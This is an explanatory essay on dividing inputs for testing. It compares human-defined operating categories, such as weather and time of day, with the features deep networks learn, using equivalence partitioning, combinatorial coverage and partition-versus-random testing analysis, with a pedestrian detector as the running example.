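# Human-defined test categories and the features deep networks learn: how to divide inputs when testing

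## Equivalence classes, operating categories and learned features

Software testers run a program on chosen inputs and check the results against what it should produce. They can try only a small fraction of the inputs the program may meet in use, so they divide the possible inputs into groups, assume that the program treats the members of each group alike, and test a few from each. This has been normal practice for programs that people write line by line since the early days of computing. A deep neural network, the kind of program that finds pedestrians and traffic signs in the camera images of many cars, learns its behaviour from example data instead. Testers still divide its inputs into groups, but they usually base the groups on a human description of the operating conditions (night, rain, motorway), and these may be quite different from the groups of inputs on which the network succeeds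 or fails.

### A few inputs in place of all of them

A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness, can take 256^307,200 forms, a number with about 740,000 digits. Most of those images are noise, but the ones that show a street are still far too many to test. Ordinary software has the same problem with only a handful of text fields. *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the entry syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), lists seven principles of testing, one of which is that nobody can test everything except in trivial cases.

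Equivalence partitioning is the textbook method for choosing a few test inputs to represent many. The tester draws up a partition, which divides the input space into cells that do not overlap and together cover it. A tester who calls a cell an equivalence class also assumes that the system treats all the inputs in it alike, which may be false. If so treated, any input in the class would expose a defect that another input in it exposes, so one test per class is enough.

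A rail company's website might have a box for the passenger's age, with three valid classes of input: up to 15 for child tickets, 16 to 64 for adult tickets and 65 to 120 for senior tickets. Negative numbers, numbers above 120 and entries that are not whole numbers form three invalid classes, which the site should reject. Six tests, one from each class, then stand for every possible entry. The tester could use 9, 40, 70, −3, 200 and "abc".

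Testers also measure their progress with a coverage criterion, a rule that lists items to exercise and scores a set of tests by the share of those items it exercises. Here the items are the six classes, so the six tests together score 100 per cent. Without the test for "abc", the score falls to 83 per cent.

A test with age 40 can stand in for tests with ages 23 and 58, partly because the specification sets one fare for everyone between 16 and 64, so the program should treat them alike. Someone can also check this by reading the code. An age passes through a few branches, points where the program's next step depends on a condition such as "age below 65", and two ages that take the same branches get the same treatment.

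Both grounds are needed. Suppose the programmer typed 60 where the specification has 65. Passengers aged 62 now get senior tickets, but the test with 40 still passes. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) describes a remedy that Weyuker and Ostrand had proposed earlier. The tester makes one partition from the specification, grouping inputs that the program should treat the same way, and another from the code, grouping inputs that it does treat the same way, and then intersects the two. Here the specification gives an adult class of 16 to 64, while the faulty code has one path for 16 to 59 and another for 60 and over. The intersection therefore has a separate cell for 60 to 64, and any test from that cell exposes the error. Weyuker and Ostrand wanted cells whose members the program processes either all correctly or all incorrectly,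 which is the ideal form of the homogeneity assumption. They conceded that nobody can produce such cells at will, since doing so would amount to proving programs correct.

Ostrand and Balcer contributed a procedure for deriving tests from a specification, a task for which testers had little firm guidance. In their category-partition method, the tester reads the specification and identifies every property of the input or environment that affects what the program does. Each property is a category. The tester splits each category into choices, combines one choice from each category into a test frame, and fills the frame with concrete values. Their example is a command that searches a file for a pattern. It has seven categories, including the length of the pattern, the use of quotation marks and whether the file exists. Combining the choices freely yields 1,944 frames, many of which make no sense,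 such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks. Constraints between choices reduce the number to 678. Marking four choices as errors that need only one test each reduces it to 125, and marking a few more as special cases leaves 40.

The final division is a matter of judgement, as Ostrand and Balcer admit. They applied the method to a component of about 35,000 program statements, which had a written specification and readable code. It produced 1,022 test cases, which led the developers to 39 bugs. An independent group then tested the component and reported 19 more implementation faults, so the careful partition had missed about a third of the faults known by that point.

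### Operating conditions as categories

A system that recognises things in camera images has no specification of that kind, because nobody can define in terms of pixels which images contain a pedestrian. Its makers can, however, write down where and when they expect it to work.

That description is called the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the term for automated driving and mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The vocabulary entry *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives the vehicle only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with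 good lane markings and no construction under way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) has published ISO 34503, which sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of such conditions so that makers can describe their systems in a common format. The standard does not cover procedures for testing the attributes in the taxonomy.

Turning an ODD into a set of test classes takes few steps. Each dimension of the ODD becomes an operating category with a finite list of values. For example, time of day can be day or night, weather can be clear, rain or snow, and road type can be motorway, country road or city street. One value from each category makes a cell, such as a city street at night in the rain. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, does this for automated trains. He groups situations with a trackside signal by the signal's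 type, state and position relative to the track. For position, he measures the distance along the track, the distance to the side and the vertical distance, and sorts them into classes such as very long, long, medium and short. Two situations that agree on all of these belong to the same equivalence class. He treats each class as an abstract test case, which the tester then has to make executable.

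The procedure is essentially the one that Ostrand and Balcer used for the search command. On the ticket website, however, age is both a category in the fare rules and a variable in the code, where the branches compare it with 16 and 65. In the perception system, weather is a category in the ODD, but the program that detects pedestrians need not mention it. People chose weather as a category because it is a sensible way to delimit where a vehicle may drive, and it may or may not also delimit something in the network. Reading the code will not settle this, and knowing what the code does helps explain why.

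### What a deep network computes

A deep network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in a camera image, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and the activations of one layer are the input of the next. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), who built DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer cars, write a two-layer network as σ(θ₂ · σ(θ₁ · x)), where x is the input, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two layers, and σ is the non-linear function. The last layer gives the answer, in their case a steering angle.

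A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. They start out more or less arbitrary, and the algorithm adjusts them step by step to bring the network's outputs on a large set of labelled examples closer to the labels. After training, the weights stay fixed.

A network's logic is in its weights, and the program that evaluates them performs much the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single photograph of an empty car park can therefore execute nearly every line of that program, which is why Tian and colleagues judge branch coverage to be of little use for testing networks. For the same reason, testers cannot use the half of Weyuker and Ostrand's method that relies on code. They can still write down which images the network should treat alike, but they have no list of paths showing which images it does treat alike.

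The activations are the obvious place to look for a substitute. When a network processes an image, the activations of all the units in a given layer form a list of numbers, the activation vector h. If the layer has 500 units, h is a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the representation space at that layer. Two images that look much the same to a person can be far apart in this space. The later layers of a simple layered network receive only h, so two images with the same h get the same answer, however different they look to a person.

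More generally, a vector that represents an input is called an embedding. The network under test produces one whenever it computes h. A tester can also get a different embedding by running the image through a separate encoder, a second network trained for another purpose. Images that are close together in the encoder's space may not be close together in the space of the network under test, so it matters which network an embedding comes from.

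A feature direction is a direction in representation space along which the activation vector h moves as some property of the input changes. For example, h might move along roughly the same line whenever a pedestrian stands out more strongly from the background, whoever the pedestrian is and whatever the street looks like. Let w be a vector of length 1 that points along a feature direction. The dot product w·h, the sum of the products of matching entries, is the projection of h onto that direction, and one can read it as the amount of the feature present in the image. In a toy layer of three units with w = (0, 0.8, 0.6), an image with h = (0.2, 1.5, 0.7) has 1.2 + 0.42 = 1.62 of the feature. An image with h = (2.0, 0.1, 0.2) has only 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20, even though its first unit has the highest activation in either image, because the first entry of w is 0.

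This reading is a model of the network and can be wrong in a particular case. A property may shift h in different directions in different scenes, so no single w captures it. A direction that strongly affects the network's answers may also not match anything people have a word for.

### A detector that errs by contrast

For example, a camera-based pedestrian detector for cars receives one image at a time and marks the pedestrians in it. It fails when it misses one. Testers might take two operating categories, time of day (day, night) and weather (clear, rain, snow), from the ODD its makers have described. These combine into six cells, such as night with rain. The testers collect images for each cell, run the detector on them, and report how often it missed a pedestrian in each cell.

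Suppose that the detector's errors depend on the contrast between a pedestrian's clothing and the background. On a dark road at night, it finds a person in a pale jacket and misses one in a dark coat. In snow, it does the opposite. A person in a grey coat against a concrete wall is as hard to detect on a clear day as a dark coat is at night. Each of the six cells then contains images on which the detector works and images on which it fails, and the testers' results for a cell depend on which clothes happen to appear in their sample. If they had sorted the same images into low, medium and high contrast, the failures would have been concentrated in the low-contrast cell.

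The detector is invented, but failures of this type occur. Tian and colleagues list several real accidents with automated cars. They attribute the 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot to image contrast, because the camera did not pick out a white truck against a bright sky. Dividing scenes by weather and time of day would have put that one in one of the least worrying cells. They attribute another crash, during a Hyundai test in 2014, to rain, so operating categories are sometimes the right ones, though even in that case the crash report also listed the direction of the sun as a cause.

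The example doesn't show that testers should drop weather and sort by contrast, because they know about contrast only by stipulation. A real detector has thousands of units and no list of the features that matter, and the next detector may depend on something else. According to ISTQB, tests drawn from a specification remain useful when the implementation changes, whereas tests drawn from the implementation have to wait until it exists and depend on how it was built. A partition by learned features would be drawn from the implementation, so retraining could make it obsolete. Such tests also tend to overlook what the implementation lacks. If the detector never learned anything about people in wheelchairs, its representation space may have no direction for them, so a tester working from learned features could miss them. A person listing the road users in the ODD might well include them.

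However, a partition helps only to the extent that its classes separate the inputs on which the system fails from those on which it works. Wiesbrock says testers should keep refining the classes of the ODD until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, but he concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. It remains an open question whether tests should follow a partition that people can write down in advance or one that matches how the network groups its inputs. It is also unclear how a tester could learn the network's grouping without having already found the failures.

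## How operating categories are turned into tests

To test the pedestrian detector by its operating conditions, its makers have to turn a written ODD into a set of images with known answers. This is difficult mainly because the conditions form far more combinations than anyone could photograph, so the testers need a rule for leaving most of them out.

### From a list of conditions to a set of images

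Testers can take conditions from the taxonomy in ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which groups them under three headings. Scenery covers fixed features such as the road surface, lanes, signs, junctions and temporary structures. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, lighting and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. The manufacturer states which of these conditions the operational design domain (ODD) includes or excludes, and sets objective boundaries for them.

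Each operating category then needs a list of values. Some attributes have natural ones (a junction is a roundabout or an intersection), but rainfall and body height are continuous, so someone has to divide them into ranges. In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) describe street scenes with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things in a scene, their properties and their relations. The ontology divides height into four ranges, with boundaries at 0.8, 1.65 and 1.8 metres. They ask whether five, six or ten ranges would be better, which can't be determined from the ontology alone.

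For ordinary systems, testers divide inputs into ranges using the homogeneity assumption, which Wiesbrock and Großmann call the uniformity hypothesis. If a braking system passes at every speed up to 5 km/h, or fails at every one, those speeds can stay in one range; otherwise the tester splits the range.

For learned systems, which always make some errors, Wiesbrock and Großmann ask only that the members of a cell have the same probability of failing, as in Wiesbrock's advice on refining an ODD. This weaker assumption requires many more tests. Under the strict version, one test settles a whole cell, but testing a single image gives almost no information about a probability. They calculate that checking a claimed failure rate of 5 per cent to within half a percentage point takes at least 9,326 tests in that one cell, with a one-in-five risk of error in either direction.

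Once the categories are fixed, the testers combine their values as Ostrand and Balcer did for the search command, select some of the combinations, and obtain at least one image for each. They can search a labelled collection, record on the road, or render scenes in a simulator, which also supplies the correct answers. A combination determines only what the categories mention, so "city street, night, rain" leaves open what the pedestrian is wearing and what is behind her. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, want these details to vary at random, and suggest recording in many real situations rather than on a test track or in a simulator. If a detector's errors depend on the contrast between pedestrian and background, the number of hard images for each combination is then a matter of chance.

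### What the standards ask for

ISO 34503 requires an ODD definition to be testable and to serve as one input to the scenario-based safety evaluation described in a companion standard, ISO 34502. Engineers first analyse the ODD to create a set of test scenarios, then check how the vehicle behaves in them. The scenarios also include details that the ODD does not, chiefly the behaviour of other road users. ISO 34503 does not cover test procedures, so testers decide how to choose which combinations of operating conditions to test.

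Other automotive standards mention equivalence classes by name. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) reports that ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, highly recommends analysing equivalence classes to derive test cases. ISO TR 4804, a set of guidelines for automated driving, mentions them as a way to avoid excessive testing. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) objects that the guidelines never define the classes mathematically, so nobody can say what testing one member of a class guarantees about the rest.

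ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, for example when a working camera and a working network miss a pedestrian. As Abrecht and colleagues describe it, the standard divides scenarios into known and unknown ones, either of which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour. Manufacturers have to validate that the remaining risk from the unknown scenarios is acceptable, and keep monitoring vehicles in the field in case the estimate was wrong or the world changes. A list of operating categories helps with the known scenarios but does little for a hazard that depends on a property nobody listed. Abrecht and colleagues also say that ISO/PAS 8800, an AI safety standard still in preparation when they wrote, drew on their way of cataloguing the weaknesses of deep networks.

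### Covering pairs of values

Cheng and Yan say there can easily be 50 categories. If each has only two values, there are 2^50 combinations, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

To avoid testing every combination of values across all categories, testers usually use t-way combinatorial coverage. The tester picks a small number t and requires that, for every group of t categories, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test. With t = 2 and 50 two-valued categories, there are C(50,2) = 1,225 pairs of categories and four pairs of values for each, so the tester has 4,900 pairs of values to cover. Each test includes a value for every category, so it covers 1,225 of these pairs at once.

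Fourteen tests are enough to cover every pair of values for 50 categories with two values each. If the categories are numbered from 0 to 49, each number can be written with six binary digits. One test gives every category its first value, and another gives every category its second. Each of the six digit positions then adds two tests. In one, a category takes its first value if its digit in that position is 0 and its second if it is 1. In the other, the values are swapped. Any two categories differ in at least one digit, so the tests together contain all four pairs of their values.

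With m categories of at most S values each, C(m,t) × S^t tests suffice to cover every combination of values from any t categories, if all combinations are possible. For a fixed t, this number grows as a power of m, not exponentially. The reduction in tests is large, but 14 images would be too little evidence to release a pedestrian detector, even if they achieved 100 per cent pairwise coverage.

Cheng and colleagues deal with part of this problem by requiring more than one test where more is at stake. In their criterion, quantitative k-projection coverage, an expert gives every value a whole-number weight, and each combination of k values needs as many tests as the product of their weights. If night has weight 3 and snow has weight 2, the set needs six images of snowy nights. The score is the number of tests that count towards these quotas divided by the sum of the quotas, so images beyond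 a quota don't raise it.

One of their examples has six data points in three categories with three values each, and every value has weight 2. Three of the points share one combination of values, two share another, and the last has a third. The three combinations have no values in common. The set scores 15 out of 18 (83 per cent) when coverage is measured by single values, but 18 out of 108 (17 per cent) when it is measured by pairs. A coverage figure therefore means little without the weights and how many values are grouped together.

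The criterion also allows for constraints between categories, such as the rule that a car on a one-lane road cannot be in the second lane. Constraints make it hard to score coverage of full combinations, because the denominator is the number of allowed combinations and no efficient method is known for counting them. For small groups, the tester only has to check whether each group appears in some allowed combination. To choose new tests, Cheng and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the combination that fills the most open quotas, add it to the set, and repeat.

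Cheng and colleagues tried this for a detector of cars ahead, with six categories: weather (three values), straight or curved road, number of lanes, current lane, car ahead or not, and oncoming car or not. The lane rule leaves 72 of the 96 combinations and 69 of the 70 pairs. Starting from five images, their tool proposed six more, which a driving simulator rendered. Together, the eleven images covered all 69 pairs. They report how coverage rose with each new image, but not whether any detector made mistakes on the images, so the trial shows only that the method can be carried out.

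They also give an example with 20 categories of three values each. Full coverage needs about 3.5 billion tests, but there are only 1,710 pairs to cover. They put the number of triples at 10,260, but it should be 30,780, because there are 1,140 groups of three categories and each group has 27 combinations.

Tests chosen to cover combinations of values do not show how often the system fails on the road. Wiesbrock and Großmann tested a ready-made object detector on sets of labelled photographs from a public collection. The sets were of equal size and covered all pairs, triples or quadruples of values in a small ontology. None reproduced the accuracy that the developer reported, and the stricter the coverage, the less the chosen images resembled the training data. In a second experiment, on labelled images of pedestrians, the developer's accuracy was about 0.955. An even spread over the combinations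 again gave a clearly different figure, while selections that followed how often each attribute occurs came much closer. Pairwise coverage can still be useful for finding failures, since a tester looking for them has good reason to include conditions such as snowy nights more often than they occur.

### Believed equivalence

Combinatorial coverage takes the cells as given. Cheng and Yan consider what to do when a test drive includes a scene that the system handles differently from others in the same cell, which shows that the cell was not an equivalence class.

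They start with a function f, for example a network that looks for a vehicle ahead in a camera image. An evaluation function evl takes an input and the network's output for it, and returns a verdict, such as "right" or "wrong". There is a list of categories, in each of which every input has exactly one value, and there is a set T of test inputs. The function demonstrates believed equivalence on T if, for any two inputs x and x′ in T:

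if x and x′ have the same value in every category, then evl(x, f(x)) = evl(x′, f(x′)).

This is the homogeneity assumption, restricted to tested inputs. A cell with only one test meets the condition automatically. So does a cell in which the network fails every test, because the definition requires only that the verdicts be the same.

A new input is consistent with the believed equivalence if it gets the same verdict as every earlier test in its cell, or if the cell has no earlier tests. Engineers can add a consistent input to T without violating the condition. If the input is inconsistent, they have to either change the function or refine the categories.

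Suppose that the pedestrian detector has found everyone in the clear-night images so far, all of them in pale jackets, and now misses a man in a dark coat. The makers can retrain the detector until it finds him, or they can decide that "clear night" was too coarse and add clothing to their categories. In Cheng and Yan's scheme, engineers change the detector f if it is wrong and refine the categories if it is correct. Their example of refinement is a detector that misses a white trailer truck in heavy snow. They would add a category for snow and separate white vehicles from others. Since the detector missed the truck, "correct" presumably means that it works as well as its design allows. Refining the categories makes the test results consistent again, but it doesn't make the detector any better at finding the truck.

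One of the two ways to refine a category is a cut, which replaces one of its values with two. For example, "night" could be split into "night with street lighting" and "night without street lighting". Every earlier test that had the old value gets exactly one of the new ones. The cut is effective if believed equivalence then holds for all the tests, including the new one. It isn't effective if the man in the dark coat and an earlier pedestrian in a pale jacket were both under street lights, because both tests would still have the same value.

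An expansion adds a category with two values, assigning the first to all earlier tests and the second to the new input. Cheng and Yan prove that an expansion is always effective, because the new input then has its own cell. However, the definition also allows a category whose values are "like the old images" and "like this new one", which would be useless for sorting the next image. A category that people can apply, such as pale or dark clothing, will usually put some earlier tests under each value. It is then not an expansion, so the proof does not cover it.

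### How many tests a refinement costs

A refinement can also lower a perfect coverage score, because some combinations that include the new values may have no test. The number of extra tests needed has a simple upper limit if, as before, there are m categories with at most S values each, and the tests covered every combination of t values before the change.

When a cut splits one value into two, each affected combination consists of one of the new values and t − 1 values from the other m − 1 categories. There are at most C(m − 1, t − 1) × S^(t−1) ways to choose those other values. For each choice, at least one earlier test included it with the old value, and that test now covers one of the two new combinations. At most one combination per choice is therefore missing, so C(m − 1, t − 1) × S^(t−1) extra tests are enough.

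After an expansion, all the earlier tests have the first value of the new category, so they already cover the combinations with that value. Only combinations with the second value can be missing. Their other t − 1 values come from the m old categories, so there are at most C(m, t − 1) × S^(t−1) of them.

Cheng and Yan give the bound as C(m, t − 1) × S^t. It is valid but has an unnecessary factor of S, because they fix one value, as above, and then still count S possibilities for it. For pairs among 50 two-valued categories, their bound is 200 extra tests, while the sharper limits are 98 after a cut and 100 after an expansion. Even the sharper limits are based on a separate test for each missing pair. After an expansion in this example, one extra test is enough if all combinations are possible. The new input already pairs the new value with one value of every old category, and a test that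 combines the new value with the opposite value in each of them covers the other 50 pairs.

Refining the categories requires few new tests. With images, the labelling probably takes more work, because someone has to go back through the whole test set to label a new category such as clothing.

### Two small driving networks

Cheng and Yan tried automatic refinement on two networks with a few numerical inputs each. One keeps a car in its lane. It takes six inputs, outputs a steering angle and is 99.8 per cent accurate. They sorted the angles into five classes, from strong left to strong right, and used these classes as the verdicts. Two inputs therefore counted as equivalent if the network steered roughly the same way for both, whether or not it steered well.

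Each input was its own category and began as a single interval. The program took the test cases one by one. When a case fell in the same cell as an earlier case from another steering class, the program found its nearest neighbours among the earlier cases and moved from the new case towards them in small steps until the steering class changed. The shortest distance to a change determined where to cut. The program then went through the inputs in a fixed order and cut the first one where the resulting interval was wide enough.

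The number of intervals grew as follows.

| Input | After 1,000 cases | After 80,000 cases | After 1,000 cases, inputs in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral velocity | 28 | 41 | 1 |
| Yaw rate | 14 | 22 | 3 |
| Lateral deviation | 13 | 18 | 9 |
| Relative yaw angle | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Previous steering angle | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Measured disturbance | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Lateral velocity has 28 intervals when the program tries it first and only one when the program tries it last. Two cases from the same cell usually differ in several inputs, so a cut on any of these could separate them, and the program takes the first that works. The intervals therefore reflect the order in which the program tries the inputs as much as what the network responds to.

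The other network controls a car's speed. Two of its five inputs were constant, and after 10,000 cases the program had split the remaining three into 307 intervals for the car's own speed, 70 for the distance to the car in front and 5 for the relative speed. Cheng and Yan suggest that own speed and distance may be the main influences on the network. They may be right, but the program also tried own speed first, distance second and relative speed last, and the experiment with the lane-keeping network shows that the order can make a large difference.

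The cuts became rarer as the tests went on, and Cheng and Yan attribute this to most new cases agreeing with old ones. But 41 × 22 × 18 × 15 × 16 × 3 gives about 11.7 million cells, and 80,000 cases can occupy fewer than 1 per cent of them. Some new cases may therefore have counted as agreeing only because they landed in empty cells, where there was no earlier case to contradict.

The shape of the cells is also a problem, because they are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. If the change from "straight" to "right turn" depends on a sum of two inputs, the boundary runs diagonally through the boxes, and no finite number of cuts can make every box uniform. More cuts only narrow the strip where inconsistent cases can appear.

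Camera images are harder to divide than the inputs of these networks. Lateral velocity has a meaning, so an engineer can read an interval of it as a condition and test it. The pedestrian detector's inputs are the brightness values of 307,200 pixels, and a threshold on one pixel doesn't describe a meaningful condition. The program cannot generate the category "snow on the road", which is a pattern across many pixels. Moving from one case towards its neighbour also works poorly for images, because the points between two photographs are double exposures. Cheng and Yan's definitions apply to images, which they use as examples, but a person has to think of each refinement for such a system.

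### The case for human categories

Despite these difficulties, there are good reasons to divide tests by conditions that people can name. The most obvious is that safety requirements are already written in those terms. In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues write such requirements as contracts: for every input that meets certain assumptions about the surroundings, the network's output must meet certain guarantees with at least a stated probability. One of their requirements for a pedestrian detector is that it should find people even when some percentage of the body is hidden. Testers can check this only if they sort images by how much of the body is hidden.

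Named conditions also make test results traceable. When the detector fails on a snowy night, an engineer can find the requirement it violated, the tests that covered the case, and the part of the ODD that might have to shrink. Cheng and Yan claim a similar benefit for refinement, since each split can be traced to the test case that prompted it.

Data collection also depends on operating conditions. A manufacturer can send a car out on a rainy night, but it cannot choose a route by which units of the network will be active there. People who had no part in training the network can also use these conditions to design tests. Wiesbrock and Großmann consider this independence essential, because test data split off from the training data will share its gaps. Cheng and colleagues argue against criteria based on a network's internal structure because engineers cannot prescribe what a neuron will represent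 and can only try to work it out after training.

ISO expects insurers, regulators and governments to refer to ODD attributes when they specify or assess automated vehicles, and they could do little with a list of directions in a network's representation space. The vehicle also needs the conditions that define its ODD, because it has to carry out a fallback manoeuvre when it leaves them.

ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition covers everything in the surroundings where a vehicle will operate. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world, so an ODD can only be a coarse description. Lists also go out of date. For example, a detector trained before electric scooters became common would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. More fundamentally, Abrecht and colleagues point out that networks often learn features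 that people find counterintuitive, and that tests built around what the developers had in mind can miss the biases that come with these features.

Burton and colleagues looked for such a feature in a small pedestrian detector. They selected feature maps (groups of units that detect the same pattern anywhere in an image) that seemed to respond to the lower half of the body. On 383 street images from Munich, they compared how often these maps were active with the pedestrians intact and with their lower halves masked. For the ten maps they list, the rates were 80 to 85 per cent with the legs visible and 5 to 25 per cent with the legs covered. They do not report miss rates, so the experiment does not show that the detector overlooks people whose legs are hidden. If it does, a test set labelled only "occluded" and "not occluded" could still give an acceptable average, because it would group hidden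 legs with hidden shoulders.

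## When a partition finds more failures than random sampling

If images with hidden legs and images with hidden shoulders are in the same cell, the test set still contains both. Combining them does harm only if another division of the images would have found more failures, or measured the failure rate more precisely, with the same number of tests. Researchers worked out most of the conditions for this between 1980 and 2001. They were writing about ordinary programs, but their formulas use only failure rates and numbers of tests, so the formulas also apply to networks.

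### Why nobody has perfect cells

Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, called their all-or-nothing cells "revealing". Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, show why testers can't have them, using a partition they call "in principle perfect but perfectly useless for testing". Their example program reads three side lengths and prints the type of triangle. Suppose a tester groups inputs by both the type the specification requires and the type the program prints. One cell contains the inputs for which both are "equilateral", and another contains those for which the program prints "equilateral" but the right answer is "isosceles". Every cell is all-or-nothing, and the program is correct exactly when every cell with mismatched answers is empty. But the tester has no way to pick an input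 from a mismatched cell without already knowing a bug. Repeatedly failing to hit such a cell doesn't show that it is empty, because only a proof can show that.

The pedestrian detector also has a perfect partition, with the images it gets right in one cell and the images it gets wrong in the other, but nobody can use that partition to choose tests. Any cells that testers can draw from will contain both kinds of image, so whether a partition finds more failures than random sampling depends on how the failure rates of its cells compare.

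### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Let θᵢ be the failure rate of cell i and wᵢ its operational share, the proportion of inputs in operation that fall into it. The tester draws nᵢ tests at random from cell i, and n tests in total. A single test from cell i passes with probability 1 − θᵢ, so all the tests from that cell pass with probability (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ. Multiplying these probabilities over all cells (the sign ∏ stands for the product) gives the chance that every test passes. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

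partition: 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ

Random sampling ignores the cells and draws all n tests from operation as a whole. The failure rate there is the average of the cells' rates, weighted by their shares:

random sampling: 1 − (1 − Σwᵢθᵢ)^n

If all cells have the same failure rate θ, the weighted average is also θ, and both formulas reduce to 1 − (1 − θ)^n. This is true for any number of cells and any way of distributing the tests among them. A partition can do better or worse than random sampling only if its cells have different failure rates.

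Even when failure rates differ between cells, the gain from partition testing may be small. Duran and Ntafos compared it with random testing by simulation in 1984, using 25 cells and one test from each. Each cell had a 2 per cent chance of failing on more than 98 per cent of its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9 per cent. These cells are close to ideal for partition testing, yet 32 random tests did as well on average as the 25 tests from the partition. Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of cells, the tests per cell and the range of failure rates. Partition testing was always more effective, but random testing was at least 80 per cent as effective in every case.

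Hamlet and Taylor found a clearer difference between partition and random testing when they made the failure-prone cells rare in operation, so that random tests seldom landed there. The chance of finding a failure had been 68 per cent with the partition and 58 per cent without it. At the setting with the widest gap, it was 71 per cent with the partition and 48 per cent without it. Uniformity within the cells mattered much less. When they let the failure-prone cells fail on anything from 20 to 100 per cent of their inputs, instead of 90 to 100, partition testing lost at most 22 per cent of its effectiveness. They concluded that a few cells with failure rates far above the average are more useful than many nearly uniform cells with ordinary rates.

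### Twenty tests of the pedestrian detector

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the testers distinguish only day from night and dry from wet weather, which gives four operating cells, and that these are equally common. In each of them, 5 per cent of the scenes have low contrast between the pedestrian and the background. The detector fails on 30 per cent of the low-contrast scenes and on 0.5 per cent of the rest. The failure rate of every operating cell is then

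0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.01975, or 1.975 per cent.

Five tests from each cell find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.98025^20, or about 33 per cent. Twenty random tests have the same chance, so the testers have gained nothing by sorting the scenes by weather and time of day.

If they sort the scenes by contrast instead, the result depends on how they distribute the 20 tests:

| Low-contrast tests | High-contrast tests | Chance of at least one failure |
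|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 19 | 36% |
| 5 | 15 | 84% |
| 10 | 10 | 97% |
| 20 | 0 | 99.9% |

The low-contrast cell is far from uniform, since the detector handles 70 per cent of its scenes correctly. It is still very useful, because its failure rate is 60 times that of the other cell. As the first row of the table shows, a team that photographs only volunteers in pale jackets on dark roads is less than a third as likely to find a failure as a team that samples at random.

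### How to distribute the tests

A tester who doesn't know the failure rates may want an allocation that can't do worse than random sampling. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, found that a partition never does worse if all its cells are the same size and get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu (1994) extended this guarantee to cells of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size.

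With nᵢ = n × wᵢ, the chance that all tests pass is the nth power of the weighted geometric mean of the cells' pass rates. With random sampling, it is the nth power of their weighted arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only if all the pass rates are equal, so the partition is at least as likely as random sampling to find a failure. For the contrast split, the geometric mean is 0.9777 and the arithmetic mean is 0.9803. Raised to the 20th power, these become 0.636 and 0.671, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 36 per cent with the split (the table's second row) and 33 per cent with random sampling.

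*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports that Chen and Yu later proved the converse, that no other allocation is safe for every program, wherever its failures are. Since a tester can't run a fraction of a test, strict proportionality is often impossible. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) gives the example of ten tests for two cells that make up 64 and 36 per cent of the inputs. The exact allocation would be 6.4 and 3.6, so the tester has to choose either 6 and 4 or 7 and 3. Chen and colleagues describe a simple procedure that gives every cell one test, then gives each further test to the cell with the fewest tests relative to its size. Here it leads to 6 and 4. The procedure needs at least as many tests as cells, so it doesn't help with the quadrillion combinations of 50 operating categories.

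Ntafos objected that proportional allocation makes partition testing resemble random testing, supposedly the weaker method. Chen and colleagues replied that proportional allocation still guarantees a test in every small cell, while random sampling may miss some of them. They also argued that the effectiveness of partition testing depends mainly on how the tester draws the cells. If every cell gets at least one test, the chance of finding a failure is at least the failure rate of the cell with the highest failure rate. That minimum is 30 per cent for the contrast split and about 2 per cent for the operating cells.

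The low-contrast cell is valuable because someone defined it, but proportional allocation raises the chance of finding a failure by only three or four percentage points. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the gains were also modest. Testers divided the inputs of published programs with planted errors into equal cells and ran one test from each. This improved on random testing by about 7.5 per cent on average, and never by more than 27 per cent.

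Large gains over random sampling require more tests where failures are more common. According to Chan and colleagues, a partition does at least as well as random sampling whenever cells with higher failure rates also have more tests relative to their size. The tester needs to know only the order of the failure rates, which might come from expert judgement or earlier versions of the program. Hamlet and Taylor suggest "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code written by the least experienced programmer, code changed late in the project, or code that makes a designer uneasy. No programmer wrote the detector's weights, so its testers would have to concentrate on suspect kinds of images instead.

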